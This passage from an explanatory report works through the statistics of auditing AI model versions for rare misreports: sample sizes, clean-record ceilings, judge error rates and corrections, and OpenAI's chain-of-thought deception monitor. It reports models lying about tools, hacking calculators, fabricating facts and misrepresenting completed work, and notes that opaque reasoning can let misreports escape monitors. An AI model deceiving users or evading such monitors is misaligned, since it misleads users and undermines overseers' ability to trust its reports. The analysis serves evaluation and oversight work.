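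Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, reached much the same view while planning studies of tumours in mice. In his simulations, the false-positive rate of the normal test could rise above 5% when the event rate was small, and at very small rates it could fall far below 5%. The normal formula also gave smaller sample sizes than the exact method and sometimes fell slightly short of the intended power. Peña's exact method guarantees the power but uses more mice than necessary. The normal formula with a margin of about 10% is probably good enough for planning an audit of rare misreports. There is little reason to analyse the results with anything cruder than the exact test, since it takes no extra effort.

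Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Their threshold suits behaviour that is neither very rare nor nearly universal, but it can be too low for rare misreports. If an auditor checks 1,000 interactions of the worse version, the same kind of interval would contain the true misreport rate only about 63% of the time, mostly because the interval has zero width when the audit finds no misreports. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead, both available in standard software.

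### Audits needed for the published ChatGPT rates

The table applies the formula to the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It shows how many audits of each version would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if those rates were the true ones.

| Category | Rate ratio | Audits of each version | Misreports expected from the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
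| Lying about tools | 3.2 | 10,600 | 22 |
| Calculator hacking | 3.2 | 62,000 | 22 |
| Fabricated facts | 1.2 | 155,000 | 500 |
| Claiming real-world experience | 1.4 | 310,000 | 153 |
| Claiming background work | 1.9 | 320,000 | 51 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 1.01 | 42 million | 109,000 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 1.01 | 49 million | 121,000 |

Lying about tools and calculator hacking have the same rate ratio, so both comparisons need about 22 misreports from the worse version. Calculator hacking is about six times rarer, so finding those 22 takes about six times as many audits. Claims of background work and claims of real-world experience need almost the same number of audits. The versions differ more in claims of background work, but these claims are rarer, which offsets the advantage.

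The figure of 42 million audits for work completion is 60 times the largest sample in the study. It is very uncertain, because the measured gap of 3 misreports per 100,000 turns has a standard error of about 13. The true gap could plausibly be zero, or as large as 28 per 100,000, which about 500,000 audits of each version would reveal. Still, confirming a gap of 3 per 100,000 by auditing is impractical. An auditor should first ask whether a difference that small would change anyone's choice of version. If not, it falls inside Bechhofer's indifference zone, and the auditor can plan to detect a larger difference.

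A sample smaller than the table requires can still produce a significant result, but is less likely to. The study's samples work out to about 32 false claims of background work from GPT-5.2 and 58 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had 2 in 9 of the two versions' conversations, so if the versions were equally honest, it would be expected to make 20 of these 90 claims. The coin-flip test, with the coin weighted to 2 in 9, gives a p-value of about 0.5%. GPT-5.4 very likely makes this false claim less often, at least as the grader counts it.

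Pooling all the categories collects more misreports but can increase the number of audits needed. If the seven kinds never overlapped, separating the two versions by their combined rates would take about 38,000 audits of each. Counting only lies about tools would take 10,600, even though they make up less than a fifth of GPT-5.4's total, because the other categories add a lot of chance variation and little difference between the versions. An auditor with good reason to expect a change in one category should count that category alone, but has to choose it before looking at the results. If the versions were equally honest in all seven categories and the tests were independent, testing each category at the 5% level and reporting whichever came out significant would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

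## What does a record with no misreports show?

In the running example, 1,000 audits find no misreports about 61% of the time for the better version and 37% of the time for the worse one. A clean record therefore limits how high a version's base rate can plausibly be but is weak evidence about which of the two versions produced it. This holds even if, as before, an audit catches every misreport.

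### The rule of three

A version with base rate p gets through n independent audits without a misreport with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the rule for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

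A clean record of 1,000 audits puts a ceiling of 0.3% on the misreport rate, three times the worse version's actual rate. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits. The better version's actual rate is half that ceiling, but an auditor who requires 3,000 clean audits will still fail it about 78% of the time for misreporting at least once.

The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this matters with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent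 has one. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. But suppose a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

Most of that reassurance comes from the doctor's starting belief, because 167 patients are too few to reveal much about a risk this small. An auditor could likewise start from the previous version's record, but would have to allow for sudden changes like the tripling of lies about tools between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

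A ceiling is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three ceiling as the test's false-positive rate made the danger look smaller. It put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while Winkler and colleagues put it at 5.3% using a rate based on all the evidence they had.

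### Comparing clean records

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. In this case, it is the probability of the result if the model is the less honest version, divided by the probability if it is the more honest one. For 1,000 audits with no misreports, the ratio is 37% divided by 61%, or about 0.61. If the model was equally likely to be either version before the audits, there is now a 38% chance that it is the less honest one.

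If both versions have clean records of the same length, the records don't show which is more honest, because the result is equally probable whichever version is worse. A longer clean record gives a lower ceiling on the misreport rate, but the difference may only reflect the number of audits. Two equally honest versions with clean records of 10,000 and 1,000 audits would have ceilings of 0.03% and 0.3%.

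*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that, because the rule of three doesn't apply once there has been an event, people may use different methods for the options they are comparing. Suppose one version has no misreports in 1,000 audits and another has one. A developer who uses the rule-of-three upper limit for the first and the recorded rate for the second will compare 0.3% with 0.1% and prefer the version that misreported. The exact test for comparing two counts avoids this, since it treats zero like any other count.

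### How much a clean benchmark can prove

Kaur's preprint, from July 2026, uses likelihood ratios to work out what a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) can establish. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The preprint claims no new mathematics, and its main results are easy to check by hand. With p₁ and p₂ again standing for the worse and better rates, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

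[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−n(p₁ − p₂))

For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and the rates in the running example, this is 0.77. A record with no misreports would lower the chance that the model is the worse version from 50% to 44%. The evidence would not be much stronger if the alternative were a model that never misreports, because the worse version has a 59% chance of producing no misreports in 520 prompts.

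The formula also gives the number of clean audits needed for a chosen strength of evidence. In the running example, it takes 1,386 clean audits to halve the odds that a model is the worse version, and 9,204 to cut them to a hundredth of their starting value. Kaur bases the choice of strength on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the odds to fall to a hundredth.

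Solving for the rate instead shows how often the worse version must misreport for a benchmark of a given size to supply that evidence. If the better version misreports half as often as the worse one, a clean result on 520 prompts can halve the odds only when the worse version's rate is at least 0.27%. For 100,000 prompts, the minimum is about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that when the rate is below the minimum, a clean result on a benchmark of that size cannot certify safety to the chosen standard. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare.

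These limits concern what a clean record would prove, but clean records may be rare. When the better version misreports half as often as the worse one, it has only a one in ten chance of producing a clean record long enough to cut the odds to a tenth, and a one in 100 chance of producing one long enough to cut them to a hundredth. A developer who can run 9,204 audits would therefore do better to count misreports than to rely on getting a clean record.

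Kaur also asks whether a clean result or a single observed failure carries more evidence. With 520 prompts and a halved rate, the likelihood ratios are:

| Worse version's rate | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A ratio below 1 favours the better version, and the further it is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. When the worse version fails on 0.133% of prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, and below it the single failure is. When failures are common enough, a single failure favours the better version. At a rate of 1%, for example, the worse version would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times. But when failures are very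 rare, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse version, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged.

The crossing point falls as the benchmark grows, and for 1,000 audits it is about 0.07%. In the running example, a clean record is therefore stronger evidence than a record with one misreport, because one misreport raises the odds by only about a fifth.

A benchmark can be too small to show that two models differ and still large enough to show that one model's rate is low. In Kaur's power audit of eight test suites, AdvBench had only a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and none of the suites reached 80%. Yet seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, enough for a run with no harmful answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. None has the 2,995 needed to show that it is below 0.1%. These results are little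 guide to the quality of the suites, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. The smallest, XSTest, isn't designed to provoke harmful answers and instead uses safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly.

### Repeated responses and changing definitions

Kaur's calculations assume that trials are independent. If misreports cluster within conversations, fewer conversations contain one, so a clean record becomes more likely at any given base rate. With ten responses from each conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction reduces 1,000 clean responses to the equivalent of 526 independent ones and raises the ceiling from 0.3% to 0.57%. Kaur regards that correction as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each conversation have its own misreport rate and puts the ceiling at about 0.43%.

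Published results often leave out the information needed for such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half the responses were failures. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can cause a failure, at between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they can't tell what share of the 1,640 responses were failures, which is closer to what users experience.

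Trials are harder to count when testers adapt each attempt to the last. Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, however many prompts it contains, although a session designed to provoke failures can provide much more evidence than a single prompt.

The other assumption is a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader flags more responses, which raises the measured rate and can lift it above the limit for certification. Going by OpenAI's coding simulation, an auditor who counted only flags at severity 3 or above would need about 960 clean tasks to halve the odds that a model was Sol and not Astra. With flags at severity 1 or 2, ten would be enough. But ten tasks without an exaggerated claim of success are evidence only about exaggeration, unless the auditor separately shows that exaggeration and severe misbehaviour are correlated.

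### OpenAI's threshold for unseen behaviours

A clean record can also cover behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misalignment in a sample of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and took this as evidence that any new kind was rarer than about 0.003%.

They got that threshold by dividing a 5% risk of missing something among the ten new kinds they allowed for, or 0.5% each. For the risk of fewer than ten sightings to be that low, a kind must appear 20 times on average, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

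The rule of three would have given 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten sightings instead of one, which raises the necessary average from 3 to 15.7 for a single kind of behaviour. Allowing for ten kinds raises it to 20. The guess of ten kinds hardly matters, since allowing for 100 would raise the average only to about 24.

The miss rate depends much more on the assumption that the audit always recognises a behaviour it has seen ten times. If it recognised such a behaviour only 90% of the time, it would miss a behaviour at the threshold rate about 10% of the time, instead of 0.5%. If there were ten behaviours at that rate and the audit's failures were independent, it would miss at least one about two times in three.

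The researchers tested this assumption once, by running the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. It found calculator hacking, but they call this result "limited positive evidence" because it involves a single, relatively common behaviour. Even at its GPT-5.2 rate of 11 per 100,000, calculator hacking was nearly four times as common as the threshold. It also leaves a visible trace, because the arithmetic appears in the browser tool. The audit could repeatedly miss a misreport that looks like an honest answer and has nothing incriminating in the chain of thought, and collecting more conversations would not help.

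The threshold is therefore best understood as a limit on the frequency of new behaviours that the audit can recognise. A behaviour just below it could still affect many people, since it would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

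### What driverless-car records could establish

Developers of driverless cars faced this problem a decade earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

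That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, with 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

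Paddock was more pessimistic in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is true of deaths but too sweeping for crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet with a 68% lower rate would have about six, and a test at 5% significance would detect the difference more than 95% of the time.

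In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a reduction of that size for the driverless car company Waymo. They compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, up to the end of 2024. The cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower, and their rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower.

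Differences in reporting were now a bigger problem than sample size. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers fail to report many real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in about 22% of them. The 68% figure depends partly on those judgements. It also applies only to Waymo's cars on the roads they used, which did not include freeways. Other companies published too little about their mileage for a comparison.

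The federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 contain no fatal crash, but the record is too short to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2024, the cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. With no deaths over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the death rate of about 7.6 per 100 million miles, seven times the national rate for human drivers. Human drivers at the national rate would cover the same distance without a death about 65% of the time. Waymo's mileage grew faster in 2025, so later records may support a firmer conclusion. Until then, inferring from the crash figures that the cars also kill fewer people means assuming that deaths fall along with ordinary crashes, which 39 million miles without a death cannot confirm.

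## What happens when audits miss misreports or raise false alarms?

If audits miss one misreport in five, telling the versions apart in the running example takes about 59,000 audits of each version instead of 47,000. If audits also wrongly flag 1% of honest interactions, the number rises to about 1.05 million. Both figures assume the same error rates for both versions. If audits catch a larger share of one version's misreports than the other's, the results can rank the versions in the wrong order, and running more audits then makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

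### The recorded rate

Write s for the detection rate, the share of real misreports that an audit catches, and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of honest interactions that it wrongly flags. The recorded rate q of a version with base rate p is then the sum of caught misreports and false alarms:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With 80% detection and no false alarms, the recorded rates in the running example are 0.08% and 0.04%. Their ratio is still 2, but the audits catch fewer misreports, so the auditor needs 1.25 times as many audits (1/0.8). Adding a 1% false-alarm rate changes the recorded rates to 1.079% and 1.0395%. The less honest version still misreports twice as often, but its recorded rate is now only 4% higher.

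Subtracting one recorded rate from the other gives

q₁ − q₂ = (s − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

Statisticians call s − f *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect audit and 0 for one that flags at random. The sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / [J² × (p₁ − p₂)²]

If audits catch 80% of misreports and raise false alarms on 1% of honest reports, the variance in the numerator is 14 times as large as with perfect audits, and multiplying by J² reduces the denominator to 62% of its value. The comparison therefore takes about 22 times as many audits as the 47,000 needed with perfect audits.

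Much of the research on this problem concerns *judges*, language models that grade the output of other models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a judge that is equally accurate on both sides of a comparison as the benign case, because its errors only rescale the measured difference. These errors don't change the direction of the difference, but they can greatly increase the number of audits needed to detect it. The paper's example judge catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones. With those error rates, the running example would need about 4.2 million audits of each version.

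### Why false alarms cost more than misses

The table shows how many audits of each version the running example needs for different combinations of errors, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate 100% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,000 | 59,000 | 94,000 |
| 0.01% | 53,000 | 69,000 | 119,000 |
| 0.1% | 110,000 | 157,000 | 346,000 |
| 1% | 681,000 | 1.05 million | 2.7 million |

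Telling the two versions apart takes 119,000 audits if the audits miss half of all misreports but wrongly flag only one honest interaction in 10,000. It takes almost six times as many if they catch every misreport but wrongly flag one honest interaction in 100. Even the less honest version has 999 honest interactions for every misreport, so a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. When audits catch 80% of misreports, a false-alarm rate of 0.06% doubles the number of audits needed.

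*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content that breaks a platform's rules. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. The paper therefore recommends minimising false alarms while keeping detection above a set level. It adds that most of its false alarms are borderline material, so an inflated rate still tracks something users dislike. The same could be true of misreports, since a grader might flag claims that are only slightly overconfident. But if the versions make equally many borderline claims, flagging them makes the difference between the versions' misreport rates harder to detect.

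Judges that do well in tests can still be wrong about most of what they flag in ordinary use, when errors are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on planted clinical errors, such as wrong medication doses. If 5% of real cases contained an error, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, but at 1% only 25% would be. These figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one. At the worse version's misreport rate of 0.1%, about 3% of such a judge's warnings would be correct.

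Developers can sometimes cut false alarms without missing more real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports on 21 automatic graders for an educational AI product. Before calibration, only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags were real failures. After the researchers changed the grading models and instructions, 43 of 88 flags were real. False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, while the number of confirmed failures rose.

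### Correcting a recorded rate

An auditor who knows s and f can solve the formula for the recorded rate to recover the base rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the worse version, it gives (1.079% − 1%)/0.79, which is 0.1%. The corrected rate is easier to interpret, but the correction does not make two versions easier to tell apart, because it divides both the difference between their recorded rates and the standard error by J. The comparison still needs 1.05 million audits of each version.

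In practice, s and f are estimates from a *calibration set*, a collection of interactions that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this extra uncertainty into account. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses the variance

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

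where m₀ is the number of honest interactions in the calibration set and m₁ the number of misreports. When p is small, almost all the calibration uncertainty comes from f. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 honest interactions and 100 misreports. The corrected rate for the worse version then has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1% it is meant to measure. If the estimate of f happens to be 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is negative. Pinning the worse version's rate down to within 20% would take about 1.5 million labelled honest interactions, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number.

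Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between positive and negative cases to shorten the interval. In the running example, the best division would be about 250 honest interactions for each misreport.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its variance grows with 1/J². Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time on both positive and negative cases, which gives a J of 0.2. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives. The researchers also tested the methods on real human comparisons of Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models. When the methods used human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the Rogan-Gladen intervals for the share that Claude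 won were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for the best alternatives.

One alternative is *prediction-powered inference*, which gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44 in the same test. The judge grades a large sample, and people label a small random subset of it. The estimate is the share of the large sample that the judge flags, minus the average amount by which the judge's labels exceed the human labels in the subset. For the worse version, the judge flags 1.079% of interactions and exceeds the human labels by 0.979 percentage points on average, which leaves an estimate of 0.1%. The method does not estimate s or f, and the judge's errors can follow any pattern as long as the labelled subset is random.

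A refinement called PPI++, which was among the best methods in that test, gives the judge's labels a weight, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. A judge that adds little information gets a weight near zero, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ is asymptotically at least as precise as the other two methods, but their simulations covered only rates between 10% and 90%. Applying their formulas to the worse version, with an 80% detection rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and an unlimited number of machine-graded interactions, gives the following results for a random set of human labels:

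| Method | Variance compared with using the human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 16 times as large |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 times as large |
| PPI++ | 6% smaller |

An auditor who has a random sample of human labels would do better to ignore this judge than to use either of the first two methods. Even PPI++ improves little with the judge, because only about 7% of the reports the judge flags are misreports.

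Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different share of positive cases from the data under study, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the case is truly positive. An auditor can therefore fill the calibration set with known misreports instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. The auditor can also reuse the set for the next version, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every version.

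### Finding the misreports an audit missed

Checking every flag by hand would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the misreports the audit missed, which are scattered among the unflagged interactions. With 80% detection, about one in 5,000 unflagged interactions contains a missed misreport for the worse version, and about one in 10,000 for the better version.

The rarity of misreports therefore makes the detection rate hard to measure too. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 62 known misreports. To find that many by reading at random, people would have to check about 62,000 interactions from the worse version and 123,000 from the better one. Those checks would already turn up more than enough misreports to compare the versions directly.

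A smaller check leaves the detection rate very uncertain. Suppose people read 3,000 unflagged interactions of the worse version and find no misreports. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged interactions could contain one. The audit's confirmed flags are 0.08% of all interactions, so the detection rate could be as low as 45%. If the same check of the better version also found none, its detection rate could be as low as 29%.

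Planting misreports takes less work than finding natural ones, and planted misreports can be used with the Rogan-Gladen correction. But misreports that researchers write or provoke may be easier to spot than natural ones. If so, the detection rate estimated from the calibration set will be too high.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had people read whole conversations to find missed defects. Their company, Lumivate, has an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and a judge grades its test conversations. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic pass/fail check had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none. Because there were so few cases, the check's true detection rate could be as high as 55% in the first batch and 14% in the second.

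The judge noticed a problem in most of these misses. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. The judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The pass/fail check did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A detection rate therefore measures the whole auditing process, and a test of the judge alone could have given a much higher figure.

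Zhang and colleagues also point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help when nothing has been flagged, because with q = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number however many defects there are. A known detection rate would still put a ceiling on the misreport rate. If an audit catches 80% of misreports, 1,000 audits without a flag put the ceiling at 3/(1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.38%, instead of the 0.3% that perfect detection would give. But the check's detection rate in the second batch may have been zero, in which case a clean record sets no ceiling.

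The exact percentages apply to one ordering agent, and the researchers deliberately included many of the long, complicated conversations where the check does worst.

### When one version is easier to catch

So far, both versions have had the same detection rate. Now suppose the audit catches 40% of the worse version's misreports and 90% of the better one's, with no false alarms. The recorded rates are 0.04% and 0.045%, so the better version looks slightly worse.

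With 10,000 audits of each version, chance still obscures most of this effect, and the more honest version has the higher count of recorded misreports about half the time. With a million audits of each, it has the higher count more than 95% of the time. With about 2.7 million, the auditor has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result that favors the less honest version. As the audit grows, the confidence interval narrows around the difference between the recorded rates rather than the difference between the true rates.

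Without false alarms, the record ranks the versions correctly only if the worse version's detection rate times its misreport rate (s₁ × p₁) is greater than the better version's (s₂ × p₂). When one version misreports twice as often as the other, the ranking is correct unless the better version's detection rate is at least twice the worse one's. A much smaller difference in false-alarm rates can reverse the ranking. If the audit catches 80% of both versions' misreports and wrongly flags 1% of the worse version's honest interactions, a false-alarm rate of 1.04% for the better version is enough to make it look worse.

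Detection rates can easily differ between versions because some misreports are harder to catch than others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge was better at catching defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic. It usually missed defects that required comparing several turns, such as a claim about a cart's contents that did not match the customer's order. Two versions could make the same number of false statements but have different audit records if one made more of the second kind. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may also catch fewer misreports from a version whose reasoning reveals less, and Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's. A developer who repeatedly selected versions using such records could end up favouring misreports that the audit cannot detect.

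*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that an apparently accurate grader can distort a comparison. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six different prompts, and an automatic grader checked the answers for unsupported claims. The grader agreed with a reference label 92% of the time on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

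Crayton then compared two follow-up prompts on the same 300 cases. One asked the model to reconsider, and the other expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The second prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the automatic grader, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, an increase that could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. However, another language model supplied the reference labels, and the sample was too small to show that false-alarm rates differed between prompts. The study also compares prompts rather than model versions, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

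### A correction that made the error larger

Sharing a calibration set between two versions halves the labelling needed to compare them. It also makes an exact estimate of f unnecessary, since f cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other. The corrected difference is the difference in recorded rates divided by J, so if the recorded rates rank the versions wrongly, a shared correction keeps the wrong ranking and can only widen the gap.

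Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with simulations and real data. In the simulations, one model was 5 percentage points more accurate than the other. Fiedler varied the judge's J for the first model, then the gap in J between the two models. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was more biased than the judge's raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to the intended 95% coverage.

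For the real data, Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could check every estimate against the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The estimates of Gemma 3's lead were:

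| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so Gemma 3 looked worse even though it was the better model. The calibration labels came from Qwen 2.5, for which the judge's J was about 0.38, and dividing the raw estimate of −12.7 by 0.38 gives a shared estimate of roughly −33. The confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Gemma 3 was worse.

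Separate calibration only partly solved the problem. With Mistral Large as the judge, the separately calibrated Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was too high, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between the two values, with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, these figures clearly signalled a problem. In mathematics, they looked acceptable and the models were almost equally accurate, but the raw and shared estimates still showed a significant lead for Qwen 2.5 under both judges. Acceptable figures therefore don't guarantee a correct comparison when the versions are nearly equal.

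These judges were much weaker than an auditor would want, and correct answers are far more common than misreports. For rare misreports, the balance between the two kinds of error changes. In the notation used here, Fiedler's formula for the bias in the first version's corrected rate, when the calibration labels come from the second, is

[ p₁ × (s₁ − s₂) + (1 − p₁) × (f₁ − f₂) ] / (s₂ − f₂)

When p₁ is 0.1%, a gap of 10 percentage points in the detection rate has the same effect as a gap of 0.01 points in the false-alarm rate.

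### OpenAI's deception monitor

The GPT-5 system card is one of the few safety reports to give error rates for a misreport audit of real traffic. The audit's chain-of-thought monitor produced flag rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's recall (detection rate) at 84% and its precision (the share of flags that are real) at 81%.

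A monitor's precision depends on how common deception is, so it can differ between sets of conversations even when the monitor's error rates are the same. If the monitor's precision was 81% on o3's responses, its false-alarm rate was just under 1%. With the same error rates, its precision on GPT-5 Thinking's responses would be only about 55%, because deception was rarer in them. The corrected deception rates would be 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for GPT-5 Thinking, a ratio of 3.4. With no false alarms, they would be 5.7% and 2.5%, a ratio of 2.3, the same as for the raw flags. If the monitor was equally accurate on both versions, the raw flags give the smallest possible ratio, and GPT-5 Thinking's advantage was probably larger.

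OpenAI does not give separate error rates for the two versions. Without false alarms, the ranking would be wrong only if the monitor's detection rate for GPT-5 Thinking was less than 44% of its rate for o3. That seems unlikely. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that, on average across a set of test environments, a monitor could infer more from GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought than from o3's. This suggests that any difference in detection made GPT-5 Thinking look worse than it was, although ordinary traffic may differ from the tests. The 84% also covers both minor and serious deception, so the rate for serious cases could be quite different.

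False alarm rates may also have differed between the two models. GPT-5 Thinking had a higher rate than o3 in one category, leaving out sources despite an instruction to cite them, but OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

The monitor worked well here because deception, as OpenAI defined it, was common. About 700 responses from each version would be enough to tell a flagged rate of 4.8% from one of 2.1%. In the running example, where misreports are rare, telling the two versions apart would take more than 900,000 audits of each with a monitor that catches 84% of misreports and has a false-alarm rate just under 1%.

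### Calibrating each version separately

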